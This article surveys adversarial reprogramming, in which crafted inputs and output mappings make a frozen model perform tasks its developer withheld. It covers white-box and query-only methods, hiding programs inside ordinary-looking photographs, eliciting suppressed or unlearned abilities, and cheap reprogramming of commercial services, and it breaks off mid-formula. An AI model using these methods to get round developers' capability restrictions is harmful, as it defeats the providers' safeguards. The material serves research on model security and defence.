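# Adversarial reprogramming: making a frozen model perform tasks its developer withheld

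## What adversarial reprogramming is and what it means to withhold a task

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained machine-learning model perform a new task without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. A model whose weights stay as the developer left them is called frozen. The adversary, the person who wants the new task done, controls only the model's inputs and how to interpret its outputs. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the method and demonstrated it on image classifiers.

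Developers often want to keep users from performing certain tasks with a model, either because the tasks are harmful or because they fall outside the service offered. A withheld task is one that the developer never enabled, or has tried to suppress, remove or confine. A capability restriction is any measure meant to stop users from getting the model to perform such a task. Many of these restrictions rely on the assumption that a user who cannot alter the model cannot alter what it does, and adversarial reprogramming tests that assumption.

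### The definition

Let f be the frozen model and let g be the new task, so that g(x) is the right answer for an input x. The inputs of the new task need not look like those of the old one. The adversary chooses two functions. The input transformation h_in turns x into something that f can accept, and the output mapping h_out translates the model's output into an answer to the new task. Reprogramming succeeds to the extent that

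h_out(f(h_in(x))) ≈ g(x)

holds for new inputs as well as for the examples that the adversary used in the search.

In the original version, h_in pads x with blank space to the size the model expects, then adds the adversarial program, a pattern of pixel values that is the same for every input. The adversary starts from an arbitrary pattern, measures how far the translated outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and adjusts the pattern to shrink the error, much as ordinary training adjusts weights. The output mapping can be a fixed list that pairs the model's labels with the new answers. Chen (2022), in *Model Reprogramming*, an overview of the field, states that this set-up requires the new inputs to be no larger than the model's own and the new task to have no more labels than the model has.

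An adversary can, for example, use an image classifier to count squares. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted under a thousand labels such as "white shark" and "ostrich". The adversary first decides that "ostrich" will mean ten squares, then places a small picture of white squares in the middle of a larger image and surrounds it with the learned pattern. When the picture contains ten squares, the classifier outputs "ostrich".

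An adversary who already has a program for g could satisfy the formula trivially by hiding that program inside h_in or h_out and ignoring f. The claim that f performs the task therefore depends on h_in and h_out being simple. They are simple in the 2018 design, where, once the search is over, the adversary only performs one addition and looks up one label, and the network does the remaining computation. Later designs often use a richer output mapping. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with the image classifier ResNet-18, a better mapping with no optimisation of the pattern outperformed a weaker mapping with long optimisation. A high score on a new task can thus depend as much on the output mapping as on the program.

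### How it differs from related techniques

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err, for instance by labelling a cat as a computer. The attacker either accepts any mistake or chooses a specific wrong answer in advance. Some alterations work on many inputs, such as a printed patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" whatever else is in view, but they always produce the same output. With an adversarial program, the output varies with the input, and the attacker does not need to know the right answer because they are using the model to find it.

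If the model is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the input x and the program θ: v₁·x + v₂·θ. The program then only adds a constant, which can push the model towards one class or another but cannot change how it processes x. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming has to exploit non-linear interactions between program and input, whereas attackers can find ordinary adversarial examples by treating the network as linear.

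Transfer learning also reuses a trained model for a new task, but usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. A lighter variant, the linear probe, leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a new output layer on the model's internal activations. Both methods need some access to the model's internals. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* that a learned input pattern, once found, needs no such access. A provider that keeps its weights on its own servers prevents unauthorised fine-tuning but still accepts inputs, which could include such a pattern.

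A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with requests its developers trained it to decline. The chatbot could already produce the answer, and it gives the answer as readable text. Reprogramming an image classifier to count squares is different, because the classifier has never done the task and has no refusal to overcome and no label for the answer. However, a learned input that restores an ability suppressed by training is both a jailbreak and a case of reprogramming.

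### Ancestors and foreseen harms

Researchers borrowed computation from other systems through their ordinary inputs before anyone did this with neural networks. In parasitic computing, demonstrated in 2001, one machine uses other machines' computation by sending them standard internet messages. Each message carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiving computer test whether the contents arrived intact. The researchers composed messages whose checksum came out right only if the contents solved a logic problem. Web servers dropped messages with wrong solutions as corrupted and answered those with right solutions with an error notice like "page not found", which the researchers read as "correct". Interpreting the notice this way corresponds to the output mapping in reprogramming.

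The other precursor comes from software security. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how attackers find a "weird machine" inside a target program. The target's bugs and features serve as instructions, and a crafted input chains them into a computation the designers never intended. Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can do something its designers thought impossible. Elsayed and colleagues note that the comparison with neural networks is limited, because an adversarial program runs only within the network and gives no access to the host computer.

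They considered theft of computation the most direct harm. For example, an attacker might make an online photo service's image classifier solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and then open accounts to send spam. They also mentioned that attackers could turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots. Beyond theft, they saw a major danger in tasks that violate the provider's code of ethics.

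These two harms were predictions, and the tasks in the 2018 experiments were harmless. Theft makes sense only if reprogramming someone else's model costs less than running one's own, which is doubtful for a task as easy as reading digits. An adversary has reason to break the provider's rules only if the model can do something that is hard to get elsewhere. The experiments with squares and digits therefore show that reprogramming works but provide little evidence about the size of either danger.

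### From attack to tool

Within two years researchers were using the method for benign purposes. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, reprogrammed general image classifiers for medical tasks such as detecting melanoma, where labelled images are scarce. They kept the word "adversarial" in the name of their method. Chen's overview instead used "model reprogramming", and explained that the original name reflected the worry that an attacker could repurpose a model without its provider noticing. Bahng and colleagues preferred "visual prompting", by analogy with the text prompts that steer language models, and wrote that prompting and adversarial reprogramming serve the same purpose under different names. Researchers also use the term "visual reprogramming".

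The names now follow purpose more than technique, though not consistently. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on a security attack, still uses "adversarial reprogramming" for the 2018 method and its successors. *ReproMIA* (2026) uses the benign name, "model reprogramming", for a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Because the technique is the same, benign studies are also evidence of what an adversary could do. This evidence is limited because most of these studies start from models that nobody has restricted.

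Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey, brought the scattered work under one definition. It has the same form as the formula above: a manipulation on the input side, the frozen model, and an alignment step on the output side. The survey fits three families of methods into it:

- model reprogramming, the line of work that began in 2018;
- prompt tuning, which feeds a model learned vectors (a soft prompt) alongside or in place of the representations of ordinary words;
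- prompt instruction, the survey's name for steering a model with written instructions or worked examples, which form a hard prompt made of ordinary tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

The methods differ in whether a person writes the manipulation or an optimiser learns it, where it enters the model, how it combines with the input, and how much translation the output needs. The 2018 method uses an optimiser to learn a pattern, adds the pattern to the raw image, and translates the model's output labels into labels for the new task. A chatbot user who puts three solved examples before a question writes the addition by hand, joins it to the text, and usually doesn't need to translate the output.

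This definition makes results about classifiers and results about language models comparable, but it is very broad. It counts every instruction to a chatbot as reprogramming, so the word no longer separates misuse from use. For a capability restriction, that distinction has to depend on whether the developer meant to withhold the task.

### Levels of access

How much an adversary can achieve depends on what they can learn about the model. With white-box access, which the 2018 experiments assumed, the adversary can read the weights and use them to compute gradients. These give the direction in which to change each element of the program to reduce the error. In other settings, white-box access often includes the freedom to modify the model, but here the adversary changes only the input.

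Anyone who holds a model's weights could fine-tune them, but there are two reasons to study reprogramming with the weights frozen. A program found on a downloaded copy of a model may also work on a copy that someone else runs, where the adversary can't change the weights. White-box experiments also come closest to showing the most that inputs alone can do, because an adversary with less information will rarely find a better program.

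Black-box access means that the adversary can only send inputs and observe outputs. Some services return a score for each possible label. Tsai and colleagues showed that an adversary can use these scores in place of gradients. The adversary nudges the program in several random directions, compares the resulting errors and estimates which way to move. This takes many queries because, for every example in the batch, each estimate requires one query per direction plus one more.

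Other services return only a label or a piece of text. A small change to the program then often leaves the output unchanged, so comparing the outputs before and after gives no information. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) analyses classifiers that return only a label. The input transformation determines which of the model's labels each input gets, and the output mapping can only rename those labels. If two inputs with different right answers get the same label, renaming cannot separate them.

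Where an adversary can insert changes matters as much as what the model returns. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by both and identifies a grey zone between white-box and black-box access, where some techniques need to supply embeddings (the vectors into which a model converts its input) or read the model's internal features. Changes to the raw input work through any interface, changes to embeddings need partial access to the model's internals, and changes at deeper layers need full access (Ye and colleagues, 2025 survey). A success with vectors inserted at every layer is therefore strong evidence about a model whose weights are public, but much weaker evidence about the same model when adversaries can only send it text.

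### Five kinds of capability restriction

**The model was never trained for the task.** The square-counting classifier is an example. Nobody blocked the task, and the only barrier is the expectation that a model does what it was trained to do. Whether the model can be reprogrammed to do the task depends on how useful features learned for one purpose are for another. In their survey, Ye and colleagues judge that current methods do well when the model already has the underlying knowledge, and that entirely new skills may require a larger model.

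**The ability is present but suppressed.** Developers suppress an ability when they train a model to refuse requests that call for it. Researchers do the same in experiments with password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a set string. The adversary's problem here is elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it has but does not ordinarily show.

**The developer removed the ability or left out its data.** Developers try to remove an ability by unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular knowledge or abilities, or they filter the relevant material out of the training data. When the model fails at a task, a user can't tell whether the ability is missing or only hidden. If a learned program restores the ability, that suggests it was only hidden. But a program optimised on many examples of the task may itself contain some of the missing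 knowledge, in which case the adversary has supplied knowledge and elicited little that was already in the model.

**The model is locked to one domain.** Non-transferable learning trains a model to work on authorised kinds of data and fail on others. For example, a classifier might work on photographs but give useless answers for drawings. An adversary could try to get around this by transforming forbidden inputs until the model treats them like authorised ones.

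**The interface limits what goes in or comes out.** The developer leaves the model unchanged but caps the length of inputs, screens them, or returns only a label when the model computed a thousand scores. The effects of some of these limits can be stated exactly. For example, a service with only two possible outputs cannot tell ten digits apart in a single query, whatever adversarial program is used.

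Guarantees of that sort are rare. For most restrictions, the evidence comes from attempts to break them. One working program proves that a restriction can fail, but a failed search doesn't prove that it holds, because the search may simply have been poor. When reprogramming worked less well in their 2018 study, Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether no better program existed or their optimiser had failed to find it.

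## Experiments on classifiers whose weights the adversary can read

In the 2018 experiments, the adversary could read the models' weights but not change them. Elsayed and colleagues took six publicly available image classifiers trained on ImageNet and used gradients computed from their weights to find each adversarial program. The classifiers came from two network families, Inception and ResNet, and correctly labelled about 76% to 80% of ImageNet photographs. The three new tasks were counting squares, reading handwritten digits, and sorting small colour photographs into ten categories.

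### How the search finds a program

The adversarial program P has the same size as the classifier's own input, 299 pixels on each side with three colour values per pixel. Its formula is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W holds the numbers the search adjusts, one for each colour value. M is a mask, which is 0 wherever the new task's picture will go and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies W and M position by position. The result is a frame with an empty window in the middle. The mask is there only to make the program easier to look at, and the method works without it. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which the classifiers use for pixel values.

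If X is the small picture with zeros all around it, the classifier receives X + P. As the output mapping, the researchers let the first ten labels on the ImageNet list stand for the ten possible answers, whatever the labels meant. If y is the right answer and h(y) is the label that stands for it, the search looks for the W that minimises

−log p(h(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²

averaged over the training examples. Here p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. The first term is large when that probability is small and falls to zero as it approaches one. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of W, multiplied by a small constant λ. It discourages extreme values, which makes the program less likely to fit accidents of the training examples.

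To make the classifier count squares, the adversary places a picture 36 pixels wide, with each square at one of 16 positions on a grid, inside a frame with about 264,000 adjustable values. The third label on the classifier's list, "white shark", stands for "three". If the classifier gives "white shark" a probability of one in a thousand for a picture with three squares in an untrained frame, the first term of the loss is 6.9. The adversary uses the gradient to move each value in the frame a little in the direction that raises this probability. The next batch contains pictures with other counts, so a frame that pushed every picture towards "white shark" would do badly. After tens of thousands of updates, the classifier should label a new picture with three squares "white shark" when it is placed in the finished frame.

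The network's first layer starts by computing weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and the program only adds constants to these sums, as it would in a linear model. The picture and the frame also occupy different pixels, so they mostly interact in deeper layers, where the network combines information from wide areas of the image.

### Results on six classifiers

The table gives the percentage accuracy of each reprogrammed classifier. The handwritten digits come from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. Guessing would score about 10% on either. The last two columns show results from control experiments.

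| Classifier | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNIST, pixels shuffled | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 17.6 |
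| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 |

The counting scores are the highest but the weakest evidence. With 16 positions and one to ten squares, only 58,650 different pictures exist, so the search may have covered most of them, and the scores could reflect memorisation. The digit results rule out memorisation, because accuracy on digits not used in the search was within one percentage point of accuracy on the training digits.

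On CIFAR-10, the programs scored well below what ImageNet classifiers can achieve on photographs of animals and vehicles. Elsayed and colleagues compared the scores to those of a fully connected network, a simple design that does not build in any relationship between neighbouring pixels. The programs for a given classifier looked somewhat similar across tasks. For instance, the ResNet programs shared a coarse, slowly varying texture.

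The researchers searched for a separate program for each combination of model and task, and did not report whether a program found on one model works on another.

### What the controls rule out

Resemblance between digits and ImageNet photographs cannot explain why reprogramming works on digits. Both contain edges and curves, so a classifier's usual features could suit digits too, which would make reprogramming ordinary transfer learning. To test this, the researchers shuffled the pixels of the digits until no strokes remained, then searched for new programs. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, and four of the six classifiers did better on shuffled digits than on intact ones.

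Digits are an easier test of this than photographs, because the brightness of individual pixels, in whatever order, reveals much about which digit is shown. When Elsayed and colleagues added shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures to the version of the paper published in 2019, accuracy was 55% to 56% on all six classifiers, against 59% to 69% for intact pictures. They had concluded in the earlier version that transfer of knowledge does not explain reprogramming, but in the published one they wrote that it does not completely explain it. The size of the drop supports the weaker claim. Shuffling reduced accuracy by 13 points on Inception V3 and by less than 3 on ResNet V2 50, so the classifiers that did best on intact photographs also relied most on spatial structure.

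To test whether reprogramming depends on ImageNet training, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones and repeated the digit experiment. Accuracy dropped to between 10% and 45% on five of the six networks, which suggests that the original training matters. But the sixth, ResNet V2 50, still reached 93%, so ImageNet training can't be necessary. The researchers suggested that the other networks failed because random weights may be badly scaled, which makes the search harder without making the task impossible. Later experiments support this explanation, since untrained networks with suitably initialised normalisation layers could be reprogrammed.

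Elsayed and colleagues also tested adversarial training, a common defence in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the model to label them correctly. An adversarially trained Inception V3 model classified digits with 97.5% accuracy under an adversarial program, the same as the ordinary version. They give three likely reasons why the defence did not help. It prepares a model for attempts to cause a specific mistake, it is designed for small changes to the input whereas a program can be large, and it may protect only the kind of data used in training.

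A provider might still hope to spot reprogrammed inputs by eye or with a filter, because photographs don't normally have a garish frame. Elsayed and colleagues therefore restricted the program in several ways, using Inception V3 and digits. A program covering only 5% of the pixels gave 83% accuracy, and one covering 24% gave 95%. The researchers also capped the change to any pixel at between 3% and 10% of its range. In another test, they shuffled the digit's pixels, scaled both digit and program down to a faint pattern, and added it to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96% across the pixel-capped and hidden versions. An input that looks like a normal photograph can therefore carry both the new task and its data, though with some loss of accuracy. The experiments did not include an automatic detector, so they don't show how hard it would be for one to find such inputs.

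### Programs for text classifiers

An optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot make a word slightly different, so the additive program does not carry over to text. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, replaced it with a learned substitution. Their program rewrites the new task's text, symbol by symbol, in the vocabulary of the classifier under attack. For each position i it looks at five neighbouring symbols and computes

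h_i = Σ_j θ[j, t_(i+2−j)], with j running from 0 to 4

where t is the original text and θ is a learned table. The entry θ[j, t] is a list of scores, one for every word that the classifier knows, so h_i adds up five such lists. A further function, softmax, turns the sum into probabilities, and the program draws one word from them. The output mapping is a fixed one-to-one list of labels, as in the image experiments.

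One of the classifiers sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a definition. The new task was to classify surnames by language, with five languages to choose from. For the surname "Murphy", the program produced a string of words that included "world", "live" and "city". The classifier labelled the string as a question about a location, and "location" stood for "Scottish", the right answer in this dataset. Portuguese names tended to become strings containing "Who", which the classifier labelled as questions about people. The Polish name "Maly" also became words like "world" and "home", so it was misclassified as Scottish.

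With white-box access, the researchers trained the table using gradients. At each position, they fed the classifier a weighted blend of words instead of a single word, since a blend can change gradually, and they sharpened the blend during training until it was close to one word. In the black-box version, the adversary knew the classifier's vocabulary but saw only its labels. The program drew random word strings, received +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, and made the rewarded strings more likely, a standard reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers have also learned additive programs for image classifiers from queries alone, using the same tanh formula.

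Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed three types of network for three tasks. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy for each task, in per cent. "Dedicated" networks are of the same three types, but the researchers trained them directly on the task.

| New task | Dedicated | White-box | Black-box | White-box, untrained network | One-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 99.8–99.9 | 97.0–99.7 | 81.0–93.5 | 44.3–93.1 | 71.5 |
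| Questions, 6 types | 96.7–98.3 | 95.2–97.6 | 68.6–95.0 | 28.2–80.0 | 83.8 |
| Arabic tweets, positive or negative | 87.3–88.8 | 83.5–88.3 | 73.5–84.0 | 50.0–84.3 | 74.8 |

White-box programs performed nearly as well as the dedicated networks. Black-box programs did worse than white-box programs in all 15 combinations of network, original task and new task, and the researchers found that REINFORCE needed careful tuning. Most of the black-box results were still far above chance, even though the interface returned only labels.

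It is less clear how much the frozen classifier contributes. A program that turns Portuguese letter patterns into the word "Who" has already done a good part of the classification. The researchers anticipated this objection and rejected a full translation model as a program, because it would need as much computation as a new classifier. They also trained a one-layer network that takes the same five neighbouring symbols as input, to test whether it could do the task by itself. It scored lower than every white-box program and 12 of the 15 black-box ones, so the frozen classifiers did contribute.

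The classifier's trained weights sometimes contributed little. To reprogram a film-review classifier for Arabic tweets, the white-box program needs a table of 5 × 955 × 10,000 entries, nearly 48 million, for a task with 1,600 training tweets. On a convolutional network, this program reached 87.0% when the network had been trained on film reviews and 84.3% when it was untrained. Most of the score therefore came from the table and the network's architecture, and less than three points came from what the classifier had learned about reviews. On a recurrent network that reads the text in one direction, however, the program reached 88.3% with the trained copy but did no better than guessing with the untrained one.

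### The cost of an arbitrary output mapping

In 2022 Bahng and colleagues tried the method on larger models and twelve benchmark datasets, including flowers, satellite images and house numbers. They enlarged each picture to fill the classifier's whole input and overlaid a learned border 30 pixels wide. Three of their models were ordinary classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and for these they kept the arbitrary output mapping of 2018. The fourth was CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to score how well a text fits an image. With CLIP the adversary can write the output mapping in words, using one caption for each answer, such as "This is a photo of a cat".

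With a learned border and arbitrary labels, the ordinary classifiers averaged between 26% and 33% accuracy over the twelve datasets. A linear probe on the same models' internal activations averaged about 72%. The models therefore computed features that separate the new categories, but the border and labels failed to use most of them. CLIP scored 54.2% with captions alone, 78.2% with captions and a learned border, and 83.1% with a linear probe. The border beat the probe on three datasets. Adding the border helped most on house numbers, where accuracy rose from 5.1% to 88.4%.

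A small test on photographs of cats and dogs points to the reason for the gap. It compared two output mappings on an ImageNet classifier. When a dog breed stood for "dog" and a cat breed for "cat", the reprogrammed classifier was right every time. When the two labels were swapped, accuracy fell to 62.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. To succeed with the swapped labels, a single pattern would have to make the network label every dog as a cat and every cat as a dog, and the search found no such pattern.

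This helps to explain why arbitrary labels did so little harm in 2018. A classifier of photographs has no settled response to a grid of white squares, so the program could attach the count to "white shark" without having to override one. Reprogramming with a fixed mapping is therefore easiest for tasks that are foreign to the model and hardest for tasks that conflict with what it already does. Bahng and colleagues saw a related pattern with CLIP, where the border helped most on datasets that differ strongly from ImageNet and on datasets whose pictures are similar enough for one pattern to serve them all.

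### Keeping the input pattern fixed

If the output mapping is the weak point, a better mapping might make the search for an input pattern unnecessary. In September 2026, *You Only Reprogram Once* tested this by leaving the input pattern at its starting value and fitting only the output mapping. When the pattern is an overlay, its starting value is zero, so the classifier receives only the enlarged picture.

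Their mapping uses all 1,000 scores that the classifier computes for an image, written as one vector z. For each new answer c it takes μ_c, the average score vector of the training images with that answer. It also estimates a matrix Σ, which records how much the scores vary, and vary together, among images with the same answer. The mapping then rates every answer by

g_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

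and picks the highest, where π_c is the share of training images with answer c. The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of scores that fluctuate a lot among images of the same kind and raises the weight of those that separate one kind from another. This is linear discriminant analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s, with a correction that keeps the estimate of Σ stable. Each g_c is only a weighted sum of the 1,000 scores plus a constant, and the adversary can compute the weights after running each training image through the classifier once.

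With ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, the mapping alone averaged 68.6% accuracy over twelve datasets. Then training the pattern for 20 rounds raised the average only to 69.3%. On a larger classifier trained on Instagram photographs, the average rose from 78.2% to 79.4%.

The 68.6% is not directly comparable with the older methods' framed results, because it comes from enlarged pictures and those come from pictures at their original size. The next table, again for ResNet-18 and in per cent, uses the same picture sizing within each column. The older methods trained the pattern for 200 rounds.

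| Output mapping | Training of the input pattern | Picture at original size inside a frame | Enlarged picture with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pairing of labels, as in 2018 | 200 rounds | 27.2 | not reported |
| Best earlier mapping fitted without gradients | 200 rounds | 46.7 | 50.7 |
| Linear layer trained together with the pattern | 200 rounds | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Discriminant mapping | none | 54.7 | 69.1 |
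| Discriminant mapping | 20 rounds | 57.0 | 71.9 |

With pictures at their original size, the new mapping without a trained pattern scores slightly lower than a linear layer trained together with one. With enlarged pictures, it scores much higher. On CIFAR-10, the mapping alone scores 60.7% when the photograph sits at its original 32 pixels in a large blank area, and 86.2% when it fills most of the input. The tiny picture and the arbitrary labels therefore probably contributed to the modest CIFAR-10 scores of 2018, whether or not the search also fell short.

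These results show that, for most of the twelve datasets, the scores the classifier would give any user for an ordinary picture already separate the new categories, so an adversary only has to interpret them differently. A photograph of one flower species may raise the scores for a certain mix of unrelated labels, and a photograph of another species may raise a different mix. In ResNet-18, the last step computes the 1,000 scores as weighted sums of 512 internal features, so a linear rule on the scores can generally do whatever a linear probe does on the features. A provider that returns all the raw scores therefore reveals about as much as one that lets users attach a probe. The method needs all of those scores.

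The clearest exception is SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed in the street. The mapping alone scored 60.6% with enlarged pictures. When the researchers held the mapping fixed and trained only the input pattern, accuracy rose to 83.4%, so the pattern must have changed how the network responds to the digits. Accuracy on traffic signs also rose, from 75.9% to 84.5%, when they trained the pattern and updated the mapping along with it. Both datasets differ a good deal from ImageNet's photographs, which agrees with what Bahng and colleagues found for CLIP. On such tasks, the input pattern provides gains that remapping the scores cannot.

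### Easy tasks and the alternative of a small model

In all these experiments, the adversary needed labelled examples of the new task to find a program or fit a mapping, and could usually have used them to train a small model of its own instead. In the text experiments, which allow a direct comparison, dedicated networks did slightly better than the best program on every task. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 programs only matched simple fully connected networks.

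Reprogramming doesn't save much effort in training either. Elsayed and colleagues made 60,000 updates with 400 images each to find the digit program for Inception V3. They therefore ran 24 million images forwards and backwards through a large network to learn a task that a far smaller network can learn. The adversary has to train the program only once, so stealing computation could still be worthwhile if the program is used very heavily.

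Among these studies, a test with CLIP comes closest to showing a frozen model supplying knowledge that the adversary lacks. With 16 labelled photographs for each of 102 kinds of flower, the mapping in *You Only Reprogram Once* reached 94% accuracy without a learned input pattern. So few photographs would make a poor training set for a new network. However, flower recognition was not a withheld task. In tests by Bahng and colleagues, the same version of CLIP named 62% of the flowers correctly from a plain caption, with no learned input.

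## Experiments through a query interface

An adversary with black-box access to a service that returns scores can still calculate a program's loss on labelled examples. Zeroth-order optimisation methods minimise a function using only such measurements of its value.

### Estimating the gradient

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, describe three steps that these methods repeat: estimate the gradient, compute a direction of descent from the estimate, and update the solution. Tsai and colleagues applied this to the additive program of 2018. Let W be the program's adjustable values, d their number, and L(W) the loss on a batch of labelled examples. The adversary draws q random directions U₁ to U_q, each a vector of length one, moves W a small distance β along each of them, and queries the service again. The estimate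 is

ĝ = (d/q) Σ_j [(L(W + βU_j) − L(W)) / β] U_j

The fraction is the slope of the loss along U_j. A random direction captures only a small part of the gradient, and the factor d corrects for this. The adversary then replaces W with W − αĝ, where α is the step size, and goes on to the next batch.

Suppose the loss is 2.30, and moving W by 0.01 lowers it to 2.28 along one direction and raises it to 2.31 along another. The slopes are −2 and +1, so the update moves W forwards along the first direction and half as far backwards along the second.

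Since each estimate takes q + 1 queries per image, the whole search takes

steps × batch size × (q + 1)

queries. With 100 steps, batches of 20 images and 10 directions, that is 100 × 20 × 11 = 22,000. With white-box access, the same 100 steps would take 2,000 runs forwards and backwards through the model, and each gradient would be exact.

The gradient estimates are crude. According to Liu and colleagues, the squared error grows in proportion to d/q, the number of adjustable values divided by the number of directions. If a picture 200 pixels wide sits inside an input 299 pixels wide, the frame around it has about 148,000 adjustable values. With 25 directions, the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, since the cosine of the angle between them is only about 0.01. The search can still progress because the errors are random and partly cancel over many steps, while the small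 correct part adds up. Most theoretical bounds on the number of queries grow linearly with d. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces d with an "effective dimension", which can be much smaller if the loss is sensitive to only a few directions.

### Medical images and paid services in 2020

Tsai and colleagues tested the method on three medical tasks. The first was recognising autism from a map of how activity in different brain regions correlates, with data from 1,034 people. The other two were grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-level scale and sorting skin lesions into seven types. Several ImageNet labels stood for each answer, and the output mapping averaged their scores. The table gives test accuracy with ResNet 50, in per cent.

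| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | White-box reprogramming | Black-box reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 |
| Retinopathy | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 |
| Skin lesions | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 |

Across all eight combinations of classifier and task, black-box programs scored 0.3 to 2.9 points lower than white-box ones. They also beat fine-tuning every time, but the fine-tuned networks seem to be a weak baseline. On the autism data, the fine-tuned networks barely beat guessing, although earlier methods designed for the task had reached 65% and 69%. On skin lesions, a fine-tuned Inception V3 did worse than the same network trained from scratch. The small gap between black-box and white-box reprogramming is therefore a firmer result than the advantage over fine-tuning.

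*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on retinopathy and skin lesions with different numbers of training images. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 5.8 points and tended to be wider when the adversary had fewer images.

Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed commercial services whose gradients users could not access. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, offered one classifier that detects indecent images and another that sorts images for content moderation. Microsoft's Custom Vision trained models on customers' labelled images without revealing the models, and the researchers used it to train a traffic-sign classifier.

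| Original task | New task | Directions | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent images (Clarifai) | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70 | $23.20 |
| Moderation (Clarifai) | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32 | $23.04 |
| Moderation (Clarifai) | Retinopathy | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15 | $3.72 |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34 | $11.16 |
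| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80 | $20.46 |

The searches were very short. The Microsoft counts equal a single pass through the 930 training images, or about 47 updates with batches of 20. The autism test set had 104 people, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about nine points. The best scores are above chance even with that margin, but it is too wide to rank the services. The retinopathy score was no better than the 73.44% of a ResNet 50 trained from scratch, though that network had twice as many training images.

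The Clarifai tests come close to the theft that Elsayed and colleagues imagined, since the researchers got a company's finished model to do an unrelated task for about $20 to $30. The Microsoft test shows less about capability restrictions, because a customer could have uploaded the brain maps and had the platform train on them directly. In both cases the fee covers only the search, and each new patient requires another query.

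### Fewer values to adjust

The error grows with the number of adjustable values, so an adversary can save queries by adjusting fewer of them. In *BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang et al., 2023), the adversary runs a public image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. A small network with 9,000 adjustable values then converts the features into a pattern that covers the whole picture. The pattern differs from image to image, so it is not strictly an adversarial program. To estimate each gradient, the adversary changes all 9,000 values at once, first in a random direction and then in the opposite one, which takes two queries per image.

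With CLIP as the service and 16 labelled images per category, the method averaged 64.0% accuracy over 14 datasets. CLIP averaged 57.6% with captions alone, 61.4% with the single pattern of Tsai and colleagues, and 71.1% with a white-box pattern. Oh and colleagues estimated that 10,000 queries would cost $12, based on Clarifai's rates.

CLIP still classified every image, but the adversary's encoder contributed a lot to its accuracy. On satellite photographs, accuracy was 73.1% with a pre-trained encoder, 49.5% with an untrained one, and 47.9% with captions alone.

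Black-box search did much worse in a larger 2026 comparison than it had in 2020. Zhang and colleagues reprogrammed an ordinary ImageNet classifier for ten datasets with 10 to 397 categories each. White-box patterns averaged 56.8% accuracy, BlackVIP 34.8% at best, and the 2020 method only 20.4%, even though each black-box method made more than 1.7 billion calls in total. The near-parity found on the medical tasks, which had at most seven possible answers, evidently does not extend to tasks with many. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they ran the older ones with published code and recommended settings.

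### Moving the work to a local model

Their own method, from *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (April 2026), avoids zeroth-order optimisation altogether. The adversary sends each training image to the service once, with no pattern added, and records the scores. They then take a public encoder and train a new output layer on it to imitate those scores, by minimising

−Σ_k p_S(k) log p_L(k)

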